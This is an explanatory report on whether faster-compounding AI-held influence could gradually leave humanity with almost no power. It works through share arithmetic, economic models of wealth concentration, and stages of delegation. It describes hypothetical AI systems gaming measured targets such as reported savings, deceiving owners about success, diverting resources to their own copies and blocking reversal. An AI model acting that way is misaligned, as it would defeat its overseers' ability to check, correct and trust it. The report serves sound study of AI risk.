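# Whether faster-compounding AI influence could lead to near-total human disempowerment

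## What is the argument, and what would count as losing nearly all power?

In writing on artificial intelligence, human disempowerment means people's loss of influence over their own lives and the course of their civilisation. Influence, or power, is the ability to affect what happens, whether through money, property, office, force, knowledge or persuasion. One hypothesis about how people could lose it rests on compound growth. If one party's influence keeps growing by a larger percentage each year than another's, the faster party eventually has nearly all the influence, however little it started with. AI systems start with very little, but people hand them decisions, and some of the influence that comes with those decisions might stay with the systems and grow.

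In a sudden takeover, AI systems deliberately try to seize power, as Leonard Dung, in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, expects systems with the wrong goals to do. On the slow route, people gradually give influence to AI systems through decisions that each look sensible, so no system needs to try to seize power.

### The argument in six steps

Each premise below comes with the question that tests it.

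1. People and institutions delegate a growing number of decisions to AI systems. (Is AI influence growing faster than human influence today?)
2. Some of the resulting influence becomes AI-held: it serves the systems' own goals, or nobody's. (How could decisions handed to AI systems become influence the systems hold themselves?)
3. AI-held influence compounds faster than human influence. (If people own the AI systems, why would human influence grow more slowly?)
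4. The gap in growth persists. (Would a growth lead last long enough, and would people notice the shift and be able to reverse it?)
5. The AI-held share of all influence therefore approaches 100%, and the human share approaches 0%. (Why does the faster-growing party's share approach everything?)
6. Control of the future depends on shares of influence, so people lose control of the future. (How much does it matter whether people keep a small share or none?)

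The claim about shares follows arithmetically from any growth lead that keeps adding up over time, so the disputes are mostly about the other five claims.

In 2024, Katja Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart published a closely related argument, AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, a threat to humanity's whole future). In their version, AI systems become much better than people at making decisions, so people give them most decisions where competence matters, and the systems also manoeuvre their way into some decisions that nobody meant to give them. Once AI systems make most decisions, humans lose control of the future. The main counterargument they list is a good one. People already own software that is far better than they are at particular tasks and makes a great many "decisions" while carrying out their will,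 yet owning it doesn't generally seem to disempower them. For example, a navigation app picks every turn on the way to a destination the driver chose.

The compounding version of the argument is less vulnerable to that reply because it doesn't depend on counting decisions. It does depend on AI systems keeping some influence and that influence then growing, which is harder to prove.

### Delegated influence and AI-held influence

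Delegation means letting an AI system make or carry out decisions on behalf of a person or institution. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, stresses that the delegator assigns authority and responsibility as well as dividing a job into tasks. It classifies delegated tasks by, among other things, how easily someone can check the result and how far anyone can undo it. Both properties matter here because a decision that people can inspect and reverse is still largely theirs.

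Whether influence counts as AI-held depends on whose goals it serves and whether people can take it back, not on how much work the AI does. Suppose the trustees of a pension fund let an AI system choose the fund's investments. If they can dismiss the system next week and get the money back, the trustees still hold the influence that comes with the money, however many trades the system makes in the meantime. The influence becomes AI-held if the fund can no longer operate without the system and the system steers the money towards ends that no trustee chose.

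Alignment matters here because a perfectly aligned AI fund manager, one that pursues what the trustees intend, would only increase the trustees' influence. Economists have long studied the contrasting case among humans, the principal-agent problem, in which someone delegates a task to an agent with different motives, who withholds information or puts their own interests first. Tomašev and colleagues think most present-day AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but add that a system can still exploit loopholes in the objective its designers gave it.

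A third possibility is easy to confuse with AI-held influence. One anonymous expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 specialists' opinions, imagined people delegating more and more to the same few tools until the two companies that own those tools had greatly increased their de facto influence. Most people would lose power in that world, but humanity as a whole would not, because the owners are people too. The compounding argument concerns humanity's total power.

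### Absolute and relative influence

A party's relative influence, or share, is its influence as a fraction of everyone's. It can fall while the party's absolute influence rises.

In a hypothetical valley, each group's share of influence equals its share of the farmland. People farm 90 hectares and AI systems farm 10 for purposes of their own, so people have 90% of the influence. Both sides clear new land until people farm 180 hectares and the AI systems 120. People now have twice as much land, but their share of influence has dropped to 60%. If the AI systems then expand to 17,820 hectares and nobody loses any land, people still farm 180 hectares but have 1% of the influence.

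If people and AIs both farm a valley, and the AIs add land much faster, people's share of the land can shrink to almost nothing even as their own farms grow. If both only want to grow food, people are still better off than when they began. But if the valley has one river, and landowners decide its course by votes weighted by hectares, people lose nearly all say in where it runs. A falling share of influence can therefore be harmless when each side can get what it wants separately, but can leave people with almost no power over decisions that both sides have to share.

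### Power-to and power-over

In *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2024) distinguishes *power-over*, the ability to get others to do what they otherwise wouldn't, from *power-to*, the capacity to do a broad range of things. Someone can be under another's power without being disempowered. Bales borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach, who sets the training and picks the positions with the team's consent and for the players' good.

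Bales derives three kinds of human disempowerment from these notions. *Domination* is illegitimate power over people, as when AI systems that run a country's armed forces and its largest firms compel its citizens to work for them. *Incapacitation* is damage to people's capacity to build flourishing lives. AI systems that took nearly all the land and energy for their own projects would incapacitate people without giving them orders, by leaving them too little to live on. *Disenfranchisement* is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. This could happen even while parliaments still met and voted, if AI systems decided what gets built and which research goes ahead. Bales's standard for disenfranchisement is strict. Rule by a single human dictator wouldn't meet it, because even a dictator's whims count as human influence.

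The three kinds of disempowerment don't have to occur together. A rich AI system could gain power over people by employing them, and the wages might leave them better able to build good lives. People could also live comfortably while having no say in where civilisation goes. In Bales's most extreme case of this, they have most of Earth while AI systems have the rest of the galaxy. If the compounding argument is right, the result is disenfranchisement. Domination and incapacitation might accompany it, but separate arguments would be needed to show that.

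Bales shows that people need not lose power just because AI systems gain it. The argument that they must, because one party's gain in power is another's loss, equivocates between power-over and power-to. Power-over has a losing side, most clearly in domination, since nobody can dominate without someone to dominate. But AI systems are usually expected to gain power-to, because money, energy and technology help with almost any goal, and so a system with almost any goal has reason to acquire them. Power-to need not have a losing side. A researcher who cures cancer may grow rich from it, and the patients who recover can do more than they could before.

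AI delegation can work this way. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) is mostly about risks, but it acknowledges that AI advice can make expertise available to people who couldn't find or afford a professional.

There are two ways to repair the inference, and both need extra premises. AI systems might seek power over people, either to use their labour or to stop them from switching the systems off. Or the systems might gain or use power-to in ways that leave people worse off. Buying up a scarce metal deposit could do this because it leaves less for others, while a new mining technique can leave everyone with more metal.

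Measuring power in percentages can lead to the same mistake that Bales diagnoses. Shares add up to 100%, so every gain in the AI share appears as a human loss, even if no person can do less than before. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) describes an AI system whose objective is to increase human power, but which might still widen the inequality in power between individual people and AI systems. Someone who looked only at shares would call that disempowerment, even if people had gained power.

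Even power-over can rise on both sides at once. Robert Gilpin, a scholar of international relations, held that one state's gain in power is necessarily another's loss. David Baldwin, in *Power Analysis and World Politics* (1979), replied that on the standard conception of power, A's ability to get B to do something can increase along with B's ability to do the same to A. For example, two countries can gain power over each other by coming to depend on each other's exports. The same might be true of people who rely on AI systems to run a power grid and AI systems that rely on people to make their chips.

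None of this refutes the compounding argument, but it does make the argument depend heavily on its last premise. A shrinking share matters mainly where people and AI systems want incompatible things, or where they have to decide something jointly, like the course of the river.

### What radical disempowerment requires

Bales concludes that AI could disempower people in various ways, but that the most radical forms require extremely strong assumptions. Whether a system would seek that much power depends largely on the scope of its goals. A trading system whose only goal is to give advice on one trade within the next minute has little use for control of civilisation, while one whose goal is to make as much money as possible, with no limit on time or method, could use almost anything it controlled.

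The case for radical disempowerment assumes that some AI systems will have goals that are broad in this way, and that people will lack the control needed to make those goals compatible with human flourishing. It also assumes that these systems will outnumber people and be far more capable at the relevant tasks, and that people will voluntarily hand them substantial power. Some routes require further assumptions. For example, AI systems would have reason to rule people only if they were strong enough to do so, still had something to gain from human labour or to fear from human resistance, and were better served by force than by trade. Bales doesn't claim that every assumption has to hold, or that disempowerment would be certain if they all did. He thinks the case is relatively strong if they hold, but that the existing arguments for them are speculative, so the matter is unsettled.

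Bales studies active takeover and explicitly sets aside other routes, including one in which AI makes the world too complex for people to understand and steer. Only some of his assumptions apply to the slow route. A gradual shift doesn't require AI to prefer force over trade, and it may not require any system with vast ambitions. In a footnote, he allows that many systems with narrow goals might together disenfranchise humanity without aiming to, though he says modelling such interactions would take a separate paper. The slow route does require AI influence to keep growing faster than human influence for long enough, despite whatever taxes, regulations and shutdowns people attempt along the way.

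A short-lived lead for AI would be enough to reduce people's influence, but they would lose nearly all of it only if the lead outlasted every correction.

### Partial and near-total disempowerment

Disempowerment is partial if people lose some influence but can still shape civilisation's main decisions or reverse the loss. It is near-total if people as a whole keep almost no influence over civilisation's course. Where a number helps, this report illustrates the near-total case with AI holding 99% of influence. That figure isn't an established threshold, and 95% or 99.9% would work as well for most purposes.

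Humanity's share of influence on a given date doesn't show whether a loss can be reversed. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, define permanent human disempowerment as the loss of both meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term trajectory and any realistic means of restoring that influence. They argue that delegation alone establishes neither loss, because people may keep effective decision rights, replacements for the systems, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. They also distinguish low influence at a given time from a high probability of never recovering it. A society could have very little influence for a decade and then regain it, while another that had more when measured could be unable to stop losing it.

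### Why any percentage is a modelling device

Talking about shares of influence assumes that influence can be added up, but there is no agreed unit for doing so. In *Money and Power* (1971), Baldwin recounts how G. E. G. Catlin complained in the 1920s that political science had no standard unit of value, as economics had in money, and how later theorists proposed that power itself could play that role. Baldwin thought the comparison misleading, because most theorists treat power as a relation between parties, whereas money is one of several means of creating such a relation. Even money has limits, since a French vending machine won't accept an American quarter.

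In his later article, Baldwin explains why other resources are even harder to add up. The owner of an oil field can sell it and buy a factory, but a state that can deter a nuclear attack has no comparable way to exchange that ability for leadership of the developing world. Some resources become liabilities in the wrong setting. For example, a candidate who threatened the voters of New Haven with nuclear weapons would certainly lose the mayoral election. Baldwin recommends always specifying who is influencing whom with respect to what.

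Recent formal work on AI hasn't supplied the missing unit. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* starts from a person's capability to attain a wide variety of goals and leaves aside people's capability to influence the power of others. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) studies how quickly a user stops second-guessing a system that can only give advice. Sienicki and Sienicki write human agency as a number between 0 and 1 but say the scale is uncalibrated.

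Any overall percentage therefore depends on weights that somebody chose. If AI systems held 40% of all wealth and no political authority, their share of influence would be 20% with equal weights on wealth and authority, but 36% with nine-tenths of the weight on wealth. Growth rates also depend on the weights, so two analysts could look at the same world and disagree about whether AI or human influence was growing faster.

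The choice of weights matters less when AI systems hold nearly all or nearly none of every form of influence. If they held 99% of each form, any weighting would give a total of 99%. But if people kept all political authority, and authority deserved even a tenth of the weight, the AI-held share could never pass 90%, however much wealth AI systems accumulated. To reach a near-total share, AI systems would have to gain almost every form of influence, or the forms that people kept would have to stop mattering.

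## Why does the faster-growing party's share approach everything?

The claim about shares rests on simple algebra that applies equally to AI, savings accounts and bacteria. The result depends only on how much faster one party grows than the other, and for how long.

### The share formula

Suppose AI-held influence starts at A₀ and grows at a rate a, while human influence starts at H₀ and grows at a rate h. If growth compounds continuously, then after t years the two amounts are

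A = A₀ × e^(at) and H = H₀ × e^(ht),

where e is a constant of about 2.718. Let s be the AI-held share, A/(A + H). The human share is then 1 − s, or H/(A + H). Dividing the AI share by the human share cancels the total and leaves the ratio of the two amounts:

s/(1 − s) = A/H = (A₀/H₀) × e^((a − h)t)

The left side is the AI share written as odds. A share of 1% means odds of 1 to 99, 50% means even odds, and 99% means odds of 99 to 1.

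The exponent, (a − h)t, is the cumulative growth gap. For example, a gap of 10 percentage points a year that lasts 20 years adds up to 0.10 × 20 = 2. If the growth rates change from year to year, the gaps still add up, and the odds still multiply by e raised to the total:

new odds = starting odds × e^(cumulative growth gap)

If the cumulative gap rises without limit, the odds do too, and the AI share approaches 100%. The starting share affects only how long this takes.

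### From 1% to 99%

Suppose AI systems start with 1% of all influence, and their influence grows 10 percentage points a year faster than people's. To reach 50%, the odds must rise from 1/99 to 1, which means multiplying by 99. That takes a cumulative gap of about 4.6, because e^4.6 is about 99, and at 10 points a year a gap of 4.6 takes about 46 years. Getting from 50% to 99% means multiplying the odds by 99 again, so AI systems reach 99% after about 92 years. If the gap were 50 points a year, they would reach 50% after about 9 years and 99% after about 18. (These figures assume continuous compounding. If influence compounded once a year, at 13% for AI systems and 3% for people, reaching 99% would take about 99 years instead of 92.)

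The share rises along an S-shaped curve. With the 10-point gap, it grows from 1% to only about 7% in the first 20 years. It then climbs from 17% to 80% between years 30 and 60 before slowing. It never reaches 100%. Once people are down to 1%, their share shrinks by a factor of ten about every 23 years, to 0.1% and then 0.01%.

A smaller starting share would delay AI systems less than one might expect. If they started with a hundredth as much, 0.01% of all influence, they would take about 46 years longer to reach any given share with a 10-point gap in growth rates, and about 9 years longer with a 50-point gap.

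As in the valley, this doesn't require people to lose anything in absolute terms. Suppose people start with 99 units of influence and AI systems with 1, and human influence grows 3% a year while AI influence grows 13%. After 92 years, people have about 1,560 units, roughly 16 times what they started with, but AI systems have about 154,000, so the human share is 1%.

The same 10-point gap could also arise if AI-held influence grew 3% a year while human influence shrank 7% a year. People would again have a 1% share after 92 years, but they'd have lost more than 99.8% of the influence they started with. Only the difference between the growth rates enters the formula, so no one could tell from the final share alone which of these had happened.

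### A lead that fades

A party can grow faster than the others forever and still not end up with everything.

Suppose the gap starts at 10 percentage points a year but shrinks by 5% a year. It is about 6 points after ten years and about 1 point after 46. AI-held influence still grows faster than human influence every year, but the gaps never add up to more than 0.10/0.05 = 2, however long the process runs. The odds therefore never rise above e²/99, or about 7.4 to 99, and the AI share levels off near 7%.

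The table shows four ways a lead might develop, all starting from an AI share of 1%.

| Growth gap | Total cumulative gap | AI share after 100 years | AI share in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points a year forever | No limit | 99.6% | Approaches 100% |
| 10 points, shrinking 5% a year | 2 | 6.9% | About 7% |
| 50 points for five years, then zero | 2.5 | 11% | 11% |
| 10 points at first, 5 after 20 years, 3.3 after 40 years, 2.5 after 60 years, and so on | No limit, but rises ever more slowly | 27% | Approaches 100%, passing 99% after about 1,960 years |

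In the third row, AI-held influence grows far faster than human influence for five years, and people still end up with 89% of the total. A large gap in growth rates over a few years is therefore weak evidence that people will lose nearly all their influence, unless there's some reason to expect the gap to continue.

Going from 1% to 99% takes a cumulative gap of about 9.2. If the gap starts at 10 points, it can shrink by no more than about 1.1% a year for the share to reach 99%, so it must take more than 60 years to halve. If it shrinks by 5% a year, it has to start at about 46 points. The requirement is easier to meet if AI influence grows superexponentially, meaning that its percentage growth rate rises over time. It is harder to meet if people sometimes take influence back, because the gap is negative in years when the human share recovers, which reduces the total.

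### Replicator dynamics

In biology, the same arithmetic goes by the name of replicator dynamics. For two types with growth rates a and h, the equation is

rate of change of s = (a − h) × s × (1 − s)

This is the share formula in another form. It also explains the S-shaped curve, since the share moves slowly when either s or 1 − s is close to zero. If one strain of bacteria in a flask doubles three times an hour and another doubles twice, the odds in favour of the faster strain double every hour. The faster strain grows from 1% of the bacteria to 99% in a little over 13 hours, if the food lasts.

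In many biological cases, a type's growth rate depends on its share of the population. A type that exploits others does well while it is rare but badly once most of its neighbours are exploiters too, so the population settles at a mixture. AI-held influence might behave like this if AI systems took the easiest opportunities first and gained less from later ones. The gap between AI and human growth rates would then close as the AI share rose.

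There are reasons to be careful about applying the biology to markets. The economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley have studied how markets redistribute wealth since the early 1980s, and they use the analogy with natural selection themselves. But in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, Blume and Easley (2008) warn that markets have no clear equivalent of genetic inheritance. They consider replicator dynamics a simple special case at best when economists apply it to markets, and suspect that many people choose it mainly because it is already available. They prefer to study what traders do with their wealth and work out from that how wealth moves, which gives firmer results and clearer conditions for when those results fail.

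### Which households end up owning the capital

The oldest of these results dates from 1928, when Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher, conjectured that if some households were more patient than others, society would eventually split into two classes, with the thrifty at the top and everyone else at subsistence. The economist Takashi Hayashi calls this an uneasy implication of the standard model of saving. If the interest rate is constant, the more patient households grow richer forever and the others' wealth dwindles. If the interest rate falls as capital accumulates, only the most patient group stays ahead.

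In *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, Robert Becker (1980) proved a version of the conjecture for households that can't borrow against their future wages. For example, a patient household might need a return of 3% a year to be willing to keep its wealth intact, and an impatient one 5%. While capital earns 6%, both save. As capital piles up, each extra machine adds less to output, so the return falls. At 4%, the impatient household spends its wealth while the patient one keeps saving. When the return reaches 3%, the patient household stops adding to its capital, and in the long run it owns all the capital.

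In Becker's model, the household that loses all its capital still has its wages. "Everything" therefore means all the capital, and people who owned almost none of it could still have a good deal of another form of influence.

The result also depends on who enters the economy. In *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, Stéphane Bouché and Mikhail Pakhnin model an economy where new people keep arriving with no capital of their own. It can settle in the state that Ramsey conjectured or in one where less patient people keep some of the capital.

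Becker's economy stops growing once the return on capital has fallen far enough. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Philip Trammell argues that advanced AI could prevent this fall. In the past, as he puts it, a third hammer wasn't worth much to someone with two hands, so more capital meant lower returns for its owners and higher wages for everyone else. This limited how far capital accumulation could widen inequality. If robots can do all the work, additional robots stay useful however many there are, and nearly all income eventually goes to whoever owns them.

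Another economist, Brian Albrecht, argues in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that this requires more than machines that can easily replace workers. As long as workers still earn something per hour, capital income can dwarf wages only if the return on capital always stays above depreciation plus the return savers require for waiting, which Albrecht considers an extreme assumption. In Becker's model, the return falls to exactly that level and accumulation stops. How long a lead based on owning capital could last depends partly on whether the same would happen in an automated economy, which is an open question.

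### Which investors survive

Wealth can also compound faster for reasons other than patience. In *Evolution and market behavior*, Blume and Easley (1992) compared investors who follow different rules for saving and investing, rational or not. They found that markets redistribute wealth according to the expected growth rate of each investor's share. If one investor's rule gives a higher expected growth rate than all the others, that investor eventually owns all the wealth in the economy.

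Their later survey includes an example in which traders bet on a repeated random event. Each trader spends the same fraction of wealth every period, then splits the rest between the outcomes in proportion to how likely they seem. Suppose they bet on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. One trader knows this, while the other thinks the coin is fair. The ratio of the informed trader's wealth to the other's is multiplied by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, after each head and by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8, after each tail. Since heads comes up more often, this ratio rises by about 2% a toss on average. The share formula therefore applies here too, except that luck makes the growth uneven. An informed trader who started with 1% of the wealth would typically have 99% after about 460 tosses.

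The trader whose belief is closest to the coin's true odds ends up with nearly all the wealth, even if that belief is wrong. From then on, prices reflect the mistaken belief.

The growth rate that matters here is the average of the logarithm of growth, which can be low even when the average return is high. Suppose a gambler repeatedly stakes everything at double or nothing on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, always betting on heads. Average wealth rises 20% a toss, but the gambler's chance of having any money left after 20 tosses is about 1 in 27,000. The betting strategy that maximises the average logarithm of growth is known as the Kelly rule, and here it means staking a fifth of one's wealth on heads each time. Pursuing profit can also lead to ruin. Blume and Easley recount a 1999 result by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner, in whose model firms that maximise their expected discounted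 dividends almost surely fail eventually, while firms with other policies have some chance of lasting forever. An AI system that gained influence quickly by taking risks that might get it shut down could therefore have a high average growth rate and still be a poor candidate for holding 99% of influence.

In *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?*, Blume and Easley (2006) showed that if traders can bet on every possible outcome (a *complete* market), their long-run survival depends only on their patience and the accuracy of their beliefs, not on their attitudes to risk. In the coin example, each trader has a "survival index": the logarithm of the discount factor, which measures patience, minus a penalty for how far the trader's beliefs are from the truth. Any trader whose index is below the highest in the market eventually has almost nothing.

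A more patient trader can therefore outgrow a better-informed one. If the informed trader has a discount factor of 0.95 and the misinformed trader has one of 0.98, the misinformed trader gains about 3.1 points a period from patience and loses about 2 from bad beliefs, so the informed trader's share falls toward zero. Better judgement, the advantage people most often expect AI systems to have, wouldn't be enough if their owners or rivals saved much more.

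If markets are incomplete, the results can fail. In one of Blume and Easley's examples, which they admit is contrived, an asset doubles a trader's money each period. One trader knows this, but another, an optimist, believes it triples and so saves more. The two start with equal wealth, but by the twelfth period the informed trader has only about 1% of the total, having had no way to bet against the optimist. In a more elaborate version where such bets are possible, the optimist's share shrinks toward zero instead.

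Economies that grow without limit are another exception, and a more important one for AI because the compounding argument usually assumes a lot of growth. The survival index assumes that total output stays within fixed bounds. If output keeps growing, it also matters how quickly a trader's appetite for more consumption wears off. A trader whose appetite persists has more reason to postpone spending and, if growth is fast enough, can take everything despite a lower survival index. An AI system with unlimited goals could have this advantage over people who eventually have enough, even if it were no more patient than they are by the original measure.

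Trammell applies these ideas to a fully automated economy. If everyone saves at the same rate and can buy the same investments, and some people invest roughly as the Kelly rule recommends, then the probability that those people own more than any given fraction of the world's wealth below 100% approaches 1 over time. If saving rates and opportunities also differ, Trammell expects the world to belong to those who start out richest, save the most, invest in a Kelly-like way and can bind themselves and their heirs to keep doing so. The models show how ownership can become concentrated among people, but they give no reason to think that it would pass to AI systems.

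### Why the past didn't work this way

Patient investors have had thousands of years to acquire everything, but they haven't. In a 2014 blog post, *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation*, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano offered an explanation of why they haven't and why AI might make the future different.

Christiano begins with a deliberately naive model in which this year's resources produce next year's, and whoever controls the resources also controls what they produce. He describes control in terms of values instead of owners. A set of values, such as utilitarian ideals or one politician's self-interest, controls a resource if somebody is using the resource to serve those values. If everyone invests everything, total resources grow but the shares stay fixed. If some spend part of their resources, their share gradually falls until extremely patient values control almost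 everything, and then the shares are fixed again.

Christiano acknowledges that the model doesn't fit the past. If it did, very patient investors would dominate the world economy and people would save nearly all their income. He thinks it fails mainly because people are the most important resource in the world, and no one can control the next generation.

The most direct effect is on values. If 1% of people share someone's values today, there's no guarantee that 1% of their grandchildren will. Even a fast-growing group can be kept from taking over if a little of its wealth passes each year to heirs who don't share its values. Suppose the wealth of thrifty families grows 10 percentage points a year faster than everyone else's, but 4% of it passes each year to heirs who aren't thrifty. If s is the thrifty families' share of all wealth, it gains 0.10 × s × (1 − s) a year from faster growth and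 loses 0.04 × s to those heirs. The gain and loss cancel when 1 − s is 0.4, so the share levels off at 60%. Machine intelligence might end such losses, because owners could probably, in time, set the values of new systems directly, or existing systems could pass their values on to their successors.

Because people are important to production, most income goes to wages. Christiano estimates that someone with 1% of the world's capital receives only about 0.3% of what the world produces, so their influence decays unless they can also capture a similar share of wages. If machines do the work, someone who owns 1% of the world's resources owns about 1% of the machines, and so also receives about 1% of the income from the machines' work.

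Death causes a similar problem, because it's hard for wealthy people to find managers who share their exact values. A fortune therefore serves slightly different ends with each generation. A machine manager could have exactly the same values as its predecessor, and copies of it might manage the same fortune indefinitely.

Governments also tax and redistribute large fortunes. Christiano's answer, the most speculative part of the post, is that machine intelligences might be as persuasive and sympathetic as people, and could gain political representation in at least some countries. If they were represented equally, there would be no particular reason to expect politics to shrink the share of influence that serves any given set of values. But governments might never let them vote, in which case taxes could keep returning wealth to people.

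One could object that nobody captures everything their property produces, because some of it is always lost to accident and luck. Christiano replies that if the losses benefit no one, they just lower the growth rate. An economy that grows 2% a year and loses 1% to random destruction has a net growth rate of 1%. If the losses benefit lucky strangers, he argues, capital owners in a world of machine workers can invest in chances to receive those gains themselves.

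In this model, machine intelligence keeps each party's share of resources stable, which could protect people. If people have 99% of the world's resources when the model begins to apply, and they invest as heavily as any AI system does, they keep their 99%. The technology that would let an AI system copy its goals into its successors would also let people pass on their goals without the usual drift, as long as they knew how to build systems that shared those goals.

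In the model, people lose their share if they spend and the AI systems don't. Suppose both earn the same return, but people spend 5% of their wealth each year on living well while AI systems reinvest everything. If the AI systems start with 1% of all resources, they would control half after about 92 years and 99% after about 184.

People could also lose their share of influence before the distribution becomes fixed. Christiano thought it plausible, though "very far from certain", that the arrival of machine intelligence would fix it permanently. He found it more troubling that influence might shift considerably during the same transition, perhaps largely to machines with values alien to people. If the distribution then became permanent, the machines would keep that influence.

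## How could decisions handed to AI systems become influence the systems hold themselves?

If AI systems hold no influence of their own, the share formula gives them a share of zero at any growth rate. Even an AI that makes a million decisions a day for its owner might hold no influence of its own. The compounding argument therefore applies only if AI systems can go from making decisions for people to holding influence that no longer serves them.

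### Four stages of delegation

Consider a hypothetical furniture company that hands its purchasing to an AI system.

At first, the managers make every important decision and the system carries out their instructions. When stocks of oak fall below 200 boards, it orders 500 more from the cheapest of three suppliers that the managers have approved.

In the second stage, the system has discretion. The managers tell it to keep costs down without running short of wood, and it chooses suppliers, negotiates prices and signs contracts. The managers have to leave some choices to the system because no instruction covers every case. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares this to a contract for a crop of peas that doesn't settle what the buyer pays if the peas are rotten. Still, the managers can read the system's contracts, overrule it or buy a different system.

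In the third stage, people can no longer judge or replace the system's choices. The company has let its human buyers go, and the system deals with 4,000 suppliers, most of which use their own AI negotiators. The board has also let the system invest the company's reserves because it handled the purchasing budget well. Nobody at the company can tell a good contract from a bad one, and switching the system off would stop the factory for months. If the system still pursues the company's interests, its influence continues to serve people, but they would struggle to find out if that changed or to do anything about it.

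In the fourth stage, the system directs resources towards goals that no person chose. It might invest the reserves in firms that will run more copies of it, or pursue a higher reported return that no longer reflects money the owners could spend. It then reinvests the gains towards the same goals.

These stages needn't happen in order. A system in the second stage might already be diverting small sums, but the managers could cancel its contract as soon as an auditor noticed. Its gains could compound for decades only if it also reached the third stage.

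### Is better software a threat to its owner?

In the *loss of control through inferiority* argument, written for AI Impacts, Katja Grace and her colleagues connect the first stage to the last in five premises.

The first claim, that AI systems will become much better than people at making decisions, covers cost and speed as well as quality of thought. A system that bought wood only as well as a human buyer would qualify if it cost a hundredth as much. Grace (2022) had already raised a doubt about this claim in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, pointing out that AI agents will have to compete with people who have AI tools, not just with unaided people. A buyer with software that compares every timber price in the world might do nearly as well as an autonomous system, especially on large decisions where a short delay matters little.

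The second is that people will therefore hand over most decisions where competence matters. Human control of cars, for example, may soon be a disadvantage and become rare. Distrust discourages this because, as Grace notes, an employer who can't tell what a system values has a reason to prefer a slightly less competent human, even if the system would have behaved well.

The third is that AI systems will also make decisions nobody meant to give them, because they can manipulate situations. In support, AI Impacts quotes the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who compares humanity to an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has no adult allies. The child has to hire someone to run it but can't reliably tell honest candidates from those who are merely good at appearing reasonable, even with interviews, work trials and references.

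The fourth premise is that humans will lose control of the future if AI systems make most decisions. The fifth is that such a future will be bad by human values, which affects how much the loss of control matters but not whether it happens. The case for disempowerment therefore depends on the fourth premise, and the counterargument about superior software is against that premise.

That counterargument is strong against the first two stages, where people can still see the results and delete the software. It also holds for some software that chooses goals or compounds wealth. A navigation app asked to pick somewhere nice for lunch chooses a goal as well as a route, but the driver can refuse to go back to a bad restaurant. Software that automatically reinvests a saver's dividends compounds wealth without taking any influence from the saver, who ends up with a larger pension.

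The reply therefore fails only when software reinvests gains to pursue goals that no person chose, and nobody can stop it. Ordinary software doesn't do this, so its good record is weak evidence about systems that would.

Grace makes a related reply that is harder to answer, because it concerns who gets the money from AI systems' work. An AI system's power would depend on whether people employ it, listen to it, pay it or let it vote, and they may do few of these things. If humans own the systems and keep that money, the systems are at a severe disadvantage in accumulating power, however clever they are. She allows that an AI that writes advertisements might still produce copy that satisfies the client while slightly furthering some goal of its own. Similarly, a purchasing system without a bank account could favour suppliers that use copies of it.

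Grace also argues that the usual case for AI takeover proves too much, since it applies almost word for word to corporations. They pursue goals, seek power and can do things that no individual can, yet people mostly keep them under control. A shorter version of the inferiority argument on AI Impacts suggests on this basis that people could keep track of which AI systems are trustworthy and make the systems compete for users, as companies do. But corporations consist of people, who can refuse orders or talk to journalists, and Grace acknowledges that this might explain why corporations are easier to control.

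### How companies lose the ability to judge

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) explains how competition could leave a company unable to check its own purchasing, even though no company would choose this. In a story he labels hypothetical, human overseers check an AI system's work carefully at first. After months without needing to correct anything, they drop the checks to save money. A firm whose system has produced good advertisements from detailed briefs for a year finds it quicker to just ask for a new campaign. Systems need money and authority to carry out such open-ended tasks, so firms give them access to bank accounts, control over other AI systems and the power to hire and fire. Companies and countries that resist lose out to those that don't.

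Each step is reasonable given what the company knows. A year without errors is evidence that a system is reliable, but that evidence comes from limited tasks done while somebody was checking.

In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano (2023) describes why people would also lose the ability to judge individual decisions. The less people understand a field, the more they have to train AI systems on outcomes, by doing what a system proposes and scoring the result. At the furniture company, a manager used to read a contract and object to it, but now the board looks at savings at the end of the year. Since AI systems act quickly and in great numbers, other AI systems do most of the monitoring.

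Christiano doesn't think this is inherently bad. He says he couldn't explain what goes on in an Amazon warehouse, and most people already rely on many things they don't understand. The difference is that today some person usually understands each of them.

Replacing the systems could become just as hard as judging them. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano imagined people delegating work to 100 billion AI "employees". People would then have no other way to get the work done, and the AI employees would collectively be powerful enough to stop people from reversing the change. The first obstacle can arise even if no AI resists, as at the furniture company, which is stuck because it no longer employs anyone who knows how to buy wood.

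A company could protect itself by keeping a few human buyers or using two rival systems. Either would cost money, and the larger the cost, the greater the company's competitive disadvantage. A rule requiring every furniture company to keep enough buyers to take over from its AI system would remove most of that disadvantage, because no rival could save money by dismissing theirs. Hendrycks also accepts that enough coordination could prevent these competitive struggles, though he says it would have to be unprecedented.

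### Where would ends that nobody chose come from?

Competition can explain why people stop checking AI systems, but not why the systems would serve goals other than people's. Christiano's 2019 post *What failure looks like* gives two reasons they would.

The first way is that machine learning makes it much easier to achieve goals that people can measure. Wealth on paper is easier to measure than effective control over resources, and a drop in reported crime is easier to measure than crime prevention. In Christiano's story, investors "own" shares in ever more profitable companies, but when they try to use the profits to affect the world, their advisers manipulate them into believing they have succeeded. A purchasing system that the board scores on reported savings might similarly find ways to change how the company calculates savings. The system would then be using its influence to raise a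 figure that no longer tracks what anybody wanted, so it would hold that influence itself even if it had no ambitions.

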